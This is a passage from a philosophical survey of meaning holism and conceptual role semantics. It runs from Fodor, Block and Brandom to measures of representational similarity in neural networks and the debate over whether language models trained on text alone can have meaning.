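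Some machines treat rules of inference differently from stored information, and this difference does not depend on what anyone calls analytic. Many reasoning programs keep their rules in one component, the inference engine, and their information in a database. Such a program can delete "whales are mammals" from the database when it receives new evidence, but it has no procedure for deleting a rule from the engine. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that a reasoner needs some rules of this kind. If the program stored the rules for "and" as further sentences in the database, it would need another rule to draw conclusions from them.

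Carroll's argument is of limited help to the molecularist because it applies only to basic rules of inference. No program has to have "whales are mammals" built into its inference engine. If a programmer did build it in, the program would be unable to revise that claim, but Fodor could reasonably say that this doesn't make the claim part of what "whale" means.

Fodor also had to explain why "bachelors are unmarried" feels different from "bachelors often live alone" if neither is true by meaning. Adapting an idea of Putnam's, he argued that there is only one way to find out whether someone is a bachelor, and that people mistake this fact about evidence for one about meaning. Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, objects that there are many ways. A telemarketer whose list contains only bachelors can tell that Smith is one by finding his name on it, without thinking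 about marriage. But whoever compiled the list presumably had to check whether Smith was married, and Fodor had said that only independent methods count. Wright is more convincing when he argues that philosophers' failure to draw a principled distinction does not show that there is none. He concludes that Fodor has not ruled out molecularism, and so has not shown that anyone needs to fall back on atomism.

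Timothy Williamson attacked molecularism from another direction in papers of 2003 and 2006. He described experts who understand a word perfectly well but reject the inference that supposedly fixes its meaning. One is real. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee argued against modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer q from p and "if p then q". His example was the American presidential election of 1980, in which Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat, Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. Before the vote, people had good reason to believe these two sentences:

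- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

Williamson argues that people can understand a word without accepting the inferences usually thought essential to its meaning. One of his examples is Vann McGee, who rejects modus ponens because of a case from the 1980 US election. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But they had no good reason to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, since Carter was the likelier alternative. McGee may be wrong about modus ponens, but Williamson thinks it would be absurd to tell a leading expert on conditionals that he does not understand "if". Williamson also imagines a man who rejects "Every vixen is a female fox" because he thinks that "every" implies existence and has come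 to believe that there are no foxes.

A molecularist can reply that McGee presumably still finds modus ponens compelling but rejects it because of his theory. If having the concept requires only finding the inference compelling, he has it. Williamson thinks that an expert could lose even this inclination and still be a competent speaker, because he would use the word well enough in other ways and belong to the community that uses it. That seems right, and it counts against any theory that requires everyone who understands a word to be disposed to make one particular inference. It would also be hasty to conclude that a machine lacks a concept because it fails to draw one of these inferences. But Williamson's experts accept most of what other speakers accept, so his examples do not show that someone could reject all of the usual inferences with "if" and still mean *if*.

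### Narrow role and wide reference

Block's two-factor theory divides meaning into an internal role and a reference. The internal role may include all of a thinker's inferences, so Block no longer tries to find a special set of them. The reference depends on the thinker's surroundings, and something like Fodor's theory might explain it. Suppose a woman believes that toads cause warts and later changes her mind. The internal role of her word "toad" has changed, but the word still refers to toads, so Block can say that she now denies exactly what she used to assert.

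He compares this with ways of classifying bathtubs. An architect may sort them by size and shape, and an accountant by price and useful life. Reference matters most for communication. If a radio announcer says that Bigbucks won the Kentucky Derby, listeners can collect their winnings without knowing how the announcer thinks of the horse. Anyone who wants to predict what the announcer himself will do needs to know more about his internal roles.

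Block's claim that narrow content by itself is neither true nor false, and so cannot be analytic, is also part of this theory. He supports it with another example involving two planets. On ours, he says "Feynman was a genius", which is true. On the other, which is otherwise like ours, the man called Feynman is a front for a shy genius who supplies all his lines. Block's double there is internally identical to him and says the same words, but his statement is false. Block and his double have thoughts with the same narrow content, so the difference in truth must come from their surroundings.

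A critic might answer that some narrow contents could still produce a truth in every possible environment. Block calls these contents "hyper-analytic" and argues that even traditional examples of analyticity need not be hyper-analytic. For example, "Water is a liquid" is false on his imagined planet of slippery grains.

Fodor and Lepore ask what keeps the two factors, role and reference, together. If they are separate, what stops a state from having the role of "water" but referring to the number four? Accepting the sentence "water is wet" might then lead someone to fetch a towel, even though the sentence would be true only if four is prime.

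Block admits that he does not know whether this is possible, but replies that Fodor and Lepore have the same problem, since they also believe that thoughts have both inferential roles and truth conditions. That is fair, but a causal theory of reference gives Fodor an answer in this case, because the number four does not cause anything. Block could use the same answer. He could also point out that the role of "water" includes its links to perception, so some liquid in the thinker's surroundings would normally cause the thought. But the more he relies on these links, the less separate the factors become, because the role then helps to determine the reference.

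The theory also leaves narrow content as unstable as before, as Block himself argues. He imagines twins who grow up in separate communities that use the word "grug", in one for beer and in the other for whisky. At ten they know so little about it that they are exactly alike inside, so "grug" has the same narrow content for both. By twelve, one knows that "grug" means beer and the other that it means whisky. Block concludes that the narrow contents now differ, so ordinary learning has changed at least one of them. Devitt disputes the argument. If the argument works, a two-factor theory protects agreement and disagreement, but it doesn't support psychological generalizations about people who share a narrow content, which narrow content was supposed to make possible.

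The theory implies that two copies of a program could have states with the same narrow content but different references. If one copy controlled a robot in a brewery and the other controlled an identical robot in a distillery, the code and memory might not show which drink each robot's symbol for the product referred to. To tell, an engineer would have to find out where each robot had been working.

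### Bilgrami's local contents

Bilgrami's *Belief and Meaning* (1992) distinguishes a word's aggregate content, which depends on everything the speaker believes about the thing, from its local content, which depends only on the beliefs that matter in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism illustrates this with an offer of sugar for someone's coffee. The host may know about the history of the sugar trade, and the guest may have strong opinions about tooth decay, but only a few beliefs matter to the offer, such as those about sugar's sweetness and appearance. The host and guest probably share these beliefs, and if so, "sugar" has the same local content for both of them even though its aggregate content differs.

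Bilgrami's view resembles molecularism within each conversation, but the relevant beliefs change from one conversation to the next, so he does not need a permanent list of the inferences that fix the meaning of "sugar".

Disagreement is harder to account for. If the guest says that sugar is bad for the teeth and the host denies it, this belief is surely relevant, but they do not share it. Bilgrami's answer is to include in the local content only what the speakers agree on. But their disagreement may be just what explains their behaviour, for instance why the guest refuses the sugar and the host takes two spoonfuls. One could reply that local content need not explain this alone, because the guest and host have different beliefs involving the shared content, and those beliefs can explain what they do.

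False beliefs that both speakers share pose a more serious difficulty. Suppose both think all sugar comes from sugar cane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from a single kind of plant. The belief is shared and relevant, so it seems to help fix what "sugar" means in that conversation. "Sugar" would then have to be a correct answer, but it is wrong because sugar also comes from beet.

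The host and guest share the belief that sugar is sweet only if they mean the same thing by "sweet", and the meaning of "sweet" in their conversation depends on further beliefs. The same problem would arise for two machines. An engineer might find that both retrieved the same sentences from their databases when processing an offer of sugar, but she could not conclude that they had the same local content unless the other words in those sentences also had the same content for both.

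### Brandom and what speakers ought to infer

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes conversation as a practice in which each participant keeps score of what the others are committed to and entitled to say. A person who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and other speakers hold her to what follows from it. If she says that a coin is gold, she is committed to its being a metal, whether or not she draws that conclusion. On his account, the meaning of "gold" depends on the inferences speakers ought to make with it.

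Brandom makes content much more stable by tying it to the inferences that are correct rather than the ones people actually make. People have had many different opinions about the atomic number of gold, but the correct inference from "this is gold" to its atomic number has not changed. Two people who make different inferences can be subject to the same standard, so they can disagree about gold and one of them can be wrong. Brandom also gives up strict compositionality. He holds that the meanings of expressions at one level of complexity determine the meanings of those at the next, even if the parts of a particular phrase do not determine its meaning by themselves. He thinks this is enough to explain how people learn to understand new sentences.

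However, if the standard is whatever the community accepts, someone has to say who belongs to the community and whether the majority or the experts decide. Experts change their minds about something every day. If all inferences contribute to meaning, each change would spread through the language, so that speakers could agree with their contemporaries but not with what was written a week earlier. A standard set by the community would also make it difficult for the whole community to be wrong.

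If an inference is instead correct whenever it preserves truth, the community can be wrong about which inferences are correct, but too many facts become part of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers the inference from "this is gold" to "this is worth less per ounce than platinum", whose correctness depends on the market. If all correct inferences contribute to meaning, a rise in the price of gold changes what "gold" means, and anyone who reads "Susan loves gold" needs to know whether it was written before or after the rise. Brandom could count only some of the correct inferences, but he would then have the molecularist's problem of saying which ones count.

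Brandom would require more of a machine than correct responses. He contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things. The parrot does not understand that red things are coloured, or that they are not green. A machine could be programmed to draw these conclusions, but on Brandom's view it would also have to be a participant that could be held to its claims and could hold others to theirs. This rules out the camera with one detector, which could qualify on Fodor's view. It also means that one cannot tell whether a machine's states have content just by examining the machine.

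### Role as what determines content

Most of the objections to holism treat a symbol's content as being its role. If the content of "squirrel" is the set of all the inferences someone makes with it, then adding one inference changes the content, because a set with a different member is a different set. But a theorist can say instead that role determines content. Content is then a function of role:

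content = f(role)

Suppose that the roles of all of a thinker's symbols depend on one another, so that every new belief changes every role. If f, the function from roles to contents, always gives different roles different contents, then every content changes too. But if f gives many roles the same content, a symbol can keep its content when its role changes, just as an election result can stay the same when one vote changes.

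Peacocke's account of "and" already works this way. The word's content is a truth function, not a set of inferences, and people can share that content even if the word's total role differs between them. Even Fodor's theory has a somewhat similar structure, since different beliefs can maintain the same connection with dogs.

For words like "squirrel", a proposal that Lewis made in 1995 shows how f might work. He suggested that a state need satisfy only most of the description that defines it. If three inferences, A, B and C, are closely linked to a word, Block explains, the definition could require

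(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C).

One speaker might accept A and B, and another B and C. They would mean the same thing by the word but could disagree about A. If the second speaker then gave up B, she would accept only C, and her word would lose its meaning. So content would depend on all three inferences but would not change every time one of them did. The definition also leaves room for Williamson's experts, who reject one inference and accept the rest. However, a looser definition is more likely to fit several different contents, and someone still has to decide which inferences to count.

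David Chalmers has developed a more general theory of this kind in *Constructing the World* (2012) and "Inferentialism, Australian Style" (2021). He holds that inferential roles determine contents but does not identify contents with roles. One kind of content in his theory is a primary intension, which assigns a word its reference, or a sentence its truth value, in each way the world might turn out to be. This assignment depends roughly on what the thinker would conclude from a full description of that world if she reasoned ideally.

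Field's conditional probabilities can illustrate why this helps. Let A be the thought that there are squirrels in the attic, let E be the evidence that a camera recorded nothing, and let each W be a complete description of a way things might be. Then

P(A | E) = the sum, over every W, of P(A | W) × P(W | E).

A householder and her neighbour may give different values to P(A | E) because one of them trusts cameras more. This is a difference in P(W | E), which reflects their opinions about what the world is like. If W describes everything in the attic, both will give P(A | W) a value of 1 or 0, and they may well agree on the value for every W. If they do, then on a theory like Chalmers's they mean the same by "squirrels in the attic", however much they disagree about the evidence. If they knew everything about the animals in the attic and still disagreed, for example about whether a flying squirrel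 counts, it would be reasonable to say that they meant slightly different things.

The theory needs a vocabulary for writing the complete descriptions. If the householder and her neighbour understood the words in W differently, their agreement about W would not show that they shared a content. So the words in the descriptions must get their contents either from something other than their roles or from their roles by a function that also ignores most differences of opinion. Fodor could therefore still ask the role theorist to say what f is, but he could not infer that contents are unstable merely from the fact that the roles that determine them depend on one another.

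## Comparing content between neural networks, 1989–2026

### Similar contents instead of shared ones

A holist who cannot say which differences in role to ignore has another reply to the instability objection. Perhaps no two people mean exactly the same thing by "squirrel", but they only need to mean something similar to talk, translate and explain each other's behaviour. Harman, Block and Stich all suggested this at some point. Two neighbours who disagree about whether squirrels carry disease still agree that squirrels climb trees, have tails and are smaller than horses, so a holist can say they mean nearly the same thing.

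The reply needs a measure of how similar two meanings are. Counting shared inferences doesn't work, because anyone who has one opinion about the size of squirrels has endlessly many (they are smaller than horses, smaller than pianos, and so on), and because some inferences surely matter more than others. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that neural networks offered a better measure, since anyone with access to the network can calculate the distance between two activation vectors.

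Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity of content would be of little use even if we could measure it. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If we know only that "is dead" expresses something similar to being dead, we can't tell whether the sentence is true when Nixon is comatose on his deathbed, a condition quite similar to being dead. Explanations of behaviour have the same problem. A woman who wants a diamond, and believes she can get one only by going to a certain shop, will try to go there. If she believes the shop sells imitation diamonds, which resemble real ones as closely as manufacturers can manage, she may well stay at home. A landscape with a tiger in it can also be very similar to one without, and noticing such differences is a large part of what minds are for.

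They also argue that similarity would undermine compositionality. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. "Leopard" is similar in meaning to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. Yet "cat" is not similar in meaning to any part of the second sentence. This shows that similarity is not transitive, which would matter to someone translating a translation. But neither sentence is part of the other, so the example doesn't show that similarity causes problems when words combine into larger phrases.

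A holist can answer much of this by keeping exact contents within one mind and using similarity only between minds. The woman's desire and her belief about the shop are both hers, so holism allows them to be about diamonds in exactly the same sense. Her sentence "Nixon is dead" can also have exact truth conditions. But a friend who says "Nixon is dead" is no longer guaranteed to be right in exactly the same circumstances. If the two of them differ only about the last few minutes of a life, they will hardly ever notice, but the holist still has to explain which differences between people are small.

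### Concepts as positions

Churchland developed his account, which became known as state-space semantics, from *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) onward. A layer with three units produces three numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. As a network learns to recognise faces, similar faces come to occupy nearby points. On this view, a concept is a position or region in such a space. Churchland drew his face space in three dimensions for convenience, and guessed that people use at least twenty.

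Suppose a face has the position (3, 5, 2) in each of two such spaces. If the first number measures the width of the nose in one space and the weight of the face's owner in the other, the match is a coincidence. Fodor and Lepore had raised this objection in their 1992 book. Two concepts can be compared by position only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. Churchland would then be explaining what makes concepts similar in meaning by assuming that dimensions can have the same meaning.

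People's spaces might also have different numbers of dimensions. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and the geometry doesn't determine how different this makes their concepts of Nebraska. Even people who share all their dimensions may weight them differently. One may care whether philosophers are well read but not whether engineers are, while another does the reverse.

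Churchland must also explain what gives a dimension its meaning. It can't be the dimension's position in the same space, because the dimensions define positions there, and its position in another space would only raise the question again. He could say that one dimension is about redness because red things affect it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why a symbol for dogs shouldn't then get its content just as directly from dogs, without relying on its position.

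### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, agreed with Churchland that a point gets its meaning from its relations to other points. They proposed comparing those relations without asking what the dimensions mean. Similarly, someone who can't make sense of the grid references on two maps can test whether the maps show the same country by comparing the distances between towns on each.

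The experimenter shows two networks the same m stimuli and records the activation vector that each stimulus produces, xᵢ in one network and yᵢ in the other. She then calculates the distance between every pair of vectors within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances:

similarity = correlation of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ with ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖, over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs

The result is 1 if every distance in one network is the same multiple of the corresponding distance in the other. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the result, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

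Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each kind of network received the samples in a different encoding, so they thought of the kinds as different species. The "real" encoding gave the strength of the light from a sample at twelve wavelengths. The "binary" encoding wrote each of these twelve numbers as eight binary digits, and the "Gaussian" encoding spread each of them over five units. The "sequential" encoding gave only the three digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with no measurements of light.

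For each encoding they trained five networks from different random starting weights. Each network had three units in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. In a second experiment they used two of the encodings and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
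| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding, second experiment | About 0.3 |

The agreement between the real and Gaussian networks is unsurprising, because the distances between samples in those two encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. Distances in the binary encoding had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those in either of the other two, so training did bring the binary networks closer to the real and Gaussian ones. The networks with different numbers of hidden units also did more than copy their inputs. In those with the real encoding, hidden-layer distances had an average correlation of only 0.232 with input distances.

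Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure in the last row to shorter training. In the first experiment, agreement between the sequential networks and the others was higher than this, but lower than agreement among the others.

They concluded that their measure was a robust criterion of similar content, the kind Fodor and Lepore had demanded. But the task probably explains much of the agreement. Training a network to sort samples into five categories tends to put all the reds close together and far from all the blues. If two networks did this perfectly, so that every sample in a category had the same vector and every two categories were equally far apart, the correlation between them would be exactly 1, however else they differed. High correlations among such networks may show little more than that they learned to give the same five answers. In 2000, Dawson and colleagues also found networks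 that had learned the same task but had quite different arrangements.

In a 2000 article, Laakso and Cottrell extended the work with a different statistic. They ranked the pairs of samples from closest to most distant in each network and then compared the rankings, so only the order of the distances mattered (Shea 2003, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*). All the networks with at least three hidden units again arranged the samples in similar ways.

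Churchland had already welcomed the results in 1998 as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. He now held that a point gets its content partly from its position relative to the other points that have content, and partly from its "causal relations to stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment". He had previously held that the content came from the point's position along the axes.

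### Does the 1999 reply reach the method?

Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland has confused two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each dimension stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, while in a neural space, each dimension is the activity level of one neuron. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, so Fodor and Lepore take them to be asking how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which is like asking how a jet and a diesel can both be engines. Churchland needed to explain instead how people with different beliefs can have similar thoughts.

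They add that the method fails even on its own terms. They take Churchland to be saying that if one creature's neurons correspond to a subset of another's, the smaller space fits inside the larger one and its states keep their contents there. Suppose one person's semantic space has only the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. Another person has the same three dimensions and puts rocks in the same place on each, but she also has a dimension for how animate things are, and she thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Her concept of a rock is surely not much like the first person's, even though the two concepts match on every shared dimension.

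By Laakso and Cottrell's measure, however, the two concepts would not be alike, because it compares distances in the whole of each space and the extra dimension changes them. For the second person, rocks are further from tables and perhaps closer to dogs than they are for the first. This would lower the correlation between the two people's distances, and it would fall further if the second person also thought, as Fodor and Lepore go on to imagine, that rocks are about as abstract as numbers. So the example is an objection to matching a subset of the dimensions, which Laakso and Cottrell did not do.

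Shea argues that the objection also relies on an assumption Churchland had given up, that each unit in the hidden layer stands for a property. Shea attaches content to clusters of points instead. If all the samples that produce points in one cluster are red, and their being red helps explain the network's answer, the cluster represents red. Networks with different numbers of units can have clusters with the same contents, even when the clusters are arranged differently. So for Shea, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is sufficient for sameness of content in networks with the same training, but not necessary.

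Fodor and Lepore's general point still holds despite these replies. Showing that two networks' states are alike in content takes a further argument beyond finding that the networks arrange their activations alike. Shea gives one for his networks by appealing to what the samples have in common and to what the modeller trained the outputs to indicate. His argument is respectable, but it means that the geometry only sorts the vehicles into groups, and that facts outside the network determine what each group is about. Laakso and Cottrell also relied on something outside the network, because they matched points between the two spaces by pairing those that came from the same colour sample.

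### Neighbours in a growing body of text

The similarity reply can also be tested on words. According to the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to linguists of the 1950s, words with similar meanings occur near similar words. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) illustrates this idea with invented counts of how often three words occur near three others.

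| | paws | bark | wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of how close two vectors a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the vectors. For dog and cat, this gives 2,714 / (91.9 × 48.2), or about 0.61. The cosine is about 0.21 for dog and bird and 0.06 for cat and bird. These vectors represent meaning holistically, since each word's vector consists entirely of its relations to other words.

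Now suppose that someone rotates the whole space by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two columns. The vector for dog becomes roughly (−19.1, 89.8, 3), the one for cat (31.1, 36.8, 2) and the one for bird (−7.1, 7.1, 47). The first two columns no longer count anything, and most of the numbers are different, but the three cosines are exactly what they were. The ordinary straight-line distances are unchanged too. (Grindrod and colleagues say the same of city-block distance, which adds up the differences column by column, but this is a slip. Between dog and cat it rises from 76 to about 104.)

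Grindrod and colleagues call a change in the words' coordinates absolute instability, and a change in their distances from one another differential instability. They argue that only differential instability could be a problem for communication. Their vectors also avoid Fodor and Lepore's question about which properties should serve as dimensions, because a count of neighbouring words is not itself a meaning. Researchers still have to choose how many words on each side count as neighbours, and this affects which words' vectors end up close together. But they can compare the options by how well the resulting models perform.

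To see how unstable such a system is, they built one from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words) and looked at each word's nearest neighbours. They then added an Ernest Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words and repeated the calculation. The second test used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word by predicting missing words. They trained it first on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, and then on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (about 21 million words).

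| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | The same nine words in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | Nine different words |
| can | Very many | Very many | The same ten words, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | Seven of the same ten words |

Adding Hemingway's story raised the cosine between "know" and "understand" from 0.95231 to 0.95284. The representation of "know" therefore changed, as the instability objection predicts, but only slightly. The representation of "glass" changed a great deal. In Stein's novel its neighbours include "chandeliers" and "prisms", which "saucer" and "waiter" replace once the story is added. Grindrod and colleagues think a theory of meaning ought to behave this way, since people really had begun to use the word differently. They expect large changes to become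 rarer as a body of text grows, because most words then have well-established neighbours that keep the other representations stable.

These results make the extreme version of the instability objection look much less serious, though they cover only a few words. Word2vec also starts from random weights, as Grindrod and colleagues point out, so repeated runs on the same text give different vectors. Without several runs on each body of text, it is hard to tell how much of the change in "atomism" came from the philosophy and how much from chance.

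The neighbours of "can" are more troubling. In the Wikipedia model, "can" is more similar to "must" (0.89) than to "might", yet "You can leave" and "You must leave" mean very different things. "Can" and "must" occur in similar places because they have similar grammar. Fodor and Lepore's complaint about the comatose man applies here too, since a high score doesn't show that two expressions are close in the respect that matters for truth.

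The scores do not establish how much similarity is enough, either. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication succeeds by degrees and that people notice only the larger failures. Their example is a guest who tells the cook that he likes peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. They also suggest that observing when people complain could reveal a threshold. That seems a sensible way to study conversation, but it measures whether people communicate well enough for practical purposes, and a critic could say that they sometimes do so without meaning the same thing.

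### Large models and convergence

The networks in these studies were small, and each comparison matched two systems by the same colour samples or written words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues proposed, much more broadly, that large models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They reasoned that photographs and sentences are both traces of the same world, and that a network that has to do many tasks well has fewer ways to do them.

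Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the captions of those pictures to language models. They listed each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match, which means fewer than two shared neighbours in lists of ten. Chance would produce about 0.1 shared neighbours among a thousand pictures, so the overlap is real, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a lasting difference.

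This test still used the captions to match points in one space with points in the other. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues did without such pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding model turns a whole passage of text into a single vector, which a search engine can use to find similar passages. Their program received vectors from two such models, but not which vectors came from the same passage. It learned to translate one model's vectors into vectors it could not distinguish from the other model's, and to recover the originals by translating back. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the vectors the second model produced for the same text, and the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without a mistake.

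That is an impressive answer to the claim that nobody could compare two semantic spaces without first identifying their dimensions. Two maps like Carnap's unlabelled railway map could similarly be matched station by station from the pattern of lines alone, but the pattern wouldn't show where any of the stations were. The two embedding models had also learned from similar kinds of text, so their agreement is little evidence about whether thinkers with very different experiences would match.

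Other researchers have found less agreement when comparing individual features instead of distances. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned list, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable property. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a single language model, changing only the random starting point. When the list had about 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent of them appeared in different runs.

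The language model and its geometry were the same every time, so the same arrangement of points evidently allows many different lists of features. Fodor and Lepore's question about what determines the choice of dimensions therefore arises again for anyone who hopes to read a model's concepts off such a list, but not for a theorist who relies only on distances.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić criticise the evidence of convergence, arguing that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of items to find what score a comparison gets by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces disappeared, but the agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. If they are right, the evidence favours lists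 of neighbours like Grindrod and colleagues' over a single correlation of all the distances.

Researchers have not settled on a measure of similarity between networks. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the literature is "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for comparing patterns of neural activity. Two networks may be similar by one method but not by another, so a holist who claims that two thinkers have similar concepts has to explain why one method measures similarity of meaning and the others do not.

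### Different properties, same distances

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of similarity, a perfect match would not show that two networks represent the same things. Suppose one network responds to the weight of a bag of apples and another responds to its price, and apples cost two dollars a kilo. Bags of 1, 2 and 5 kilos cost 2, 4 and 10 dollars. The differences between pairs of bags are 1, 3 and 4 in kilos, and 2, 6 and 8 in dollars. The correlation between these two sets of differences is exactly 1, even though the networks represent different quantities.

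If the shop halves the price of the largest bag, the differences in price become 2, 1 and 3, and the correlation drops to about 0.33. So an experimenter can often distinguish two properties by choosing stimuli in which they don't vary together. But she has to think of the right stimuli, and sometimes there are none. If every animal with either a heart or kidneys has both, no set of animals will distinguish a network that responds to hearts from one that responds to kidneys.

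Laakso and Cottrell's sequential encoding is a real case of this. It numbered the colour samples by their position in a list that began with 115 reds, followed by 120 yellows and then the other colours. A network could therefore learn to answer "red" to every number up to 115 without receiving any information about light. To the extent that its hidden layer matched those of the other networks, it did so because its designers had grouped the list by colour. If it represented red because they had trained it to label red samples, that content comes from its training rather than from the match between the distances.

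Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they test computer models of the brain against recordings, because nobody knows which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron or patch of tissue. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses this problem by comparing differences between responses, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. The method became popular, but Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues found that it had produced contradictory results about how closely artificial networks resemble the primate visual system. They attribute such conflicts to researchers mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar responses. Complex images contain many properties at once, so two systems can respond to different properties and still produce the same pattern of differences between images.

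Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that the method leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain. But two systems with different mechanisms could still share contents. The apples example is a bigger problem for a theory of content, because the two networks in it respond to different things.

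Distances can also overweight some of what a network has learned. Simple features of the input often account for more of the variation in a trained network's activations than complicated ones do, even after the network has learned both reliably. Two networks might therefore score as highly similar because they represent the simple features alike, even if they differ on a complicated feature that affects their answers just as much.

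A defender of Churchland can point out that he never relied on geometry alone, since his second condition concerns what causes a point's activation. The apple networks fail that condition because weight causes activity in one and price in the other. But if causes have to distinguish weight from price, the defender still has to answer Fodor and Lepore's earlier question of whether the distances add anything to the content beyond what the causes already determine.

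Comparisons of distances might contribute something like Block's narrow content. Such a comparison could show that thoughts of the Morning Star and of the Evening Star have different places among a person's other thoughts, but not that either is about Venus. It would be useful to a holist who wants to explain how two people can think alike despite their different beliefs, but she could not use it to determine whether they are thinking about the same thing.

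## Conceptual role and reference in language models, 2020–2026

Two networks can have similarly arranged vectors that refer to different things, or to nothing. This problem became widely debated for language models in 2020, when the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in "Climbing towards NLU" that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning strings of words, cannot learn meaning. They held that a sentence's meaning depends on what speakers use it to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. A model trained on text receives only the strings, not those things.

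Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land. It learns which words go with which, and can eventually use them correctly, but it has never come across anything the people talk about. If someone showed it several objects and asked for the coconut, its skill with the word would not help it choose. Knowing that "coconut" often occurs near "palm" would not help either, because the octopus could not pick out a palm. Searle had argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, even in a robot with a camera. Bender and Koller draw a narrower conclusion about what a system can learn from text, which leaves open whether a model with a camera would do better.

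### Piantadosi and Hill's reply

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume without argument that reference is the key to meaning. The word "justice" is meaningful, but nobody can point to its referent. People can also think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that couldn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine.

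These examples show that an expression can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole language could. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense to people who can use "aphid" and "accordion" for real aphids and accordions, whereas none of the octopus's words is connected to any real thing. Piantadosi and Hill also mention the Morning Star and the Evening Star, but that example shows only that there is more to meaning than reference.

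Piantadosi and Hill hold a version of conceptual-role semantics. A postage stamp could be made of glass or consist of a barcode, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill think that people know a stamp's role, which is roughly that one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model has acquired part of this role if it connects stamps with letters, payment and delivery in the right way, and this depends on how its internal states relate to one another. They conclude that nobody can tell what a model means, or fails to mean, from its architecture or its training data.

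This goes too far, since training data can at least show what a model had no chance to learn. A network trained only on records of chess games will not have a role for "stamp". So Piantadosi and Hill need some reason to think that text contains enough information about conceptual roles. They argue that people produced the text by using their concepts, just as gravity produced the movements of the moon from which physicists worked out a theory of gravity. They also cite the result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a dynamical system with several changing quantities from a record of only one of them. For instance, one can use repeated readings of a pendulum's angle to recover the loop that its angle and speed trace out together. But an oscillating electrical circuit can produce the same loop, and the readings alone don't show which system they came from. The analogy therefore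 supports the claim that text can reveal how concepts are related, but not the claim that it reveals what they are about.

### The evidence of 2022 and later findings

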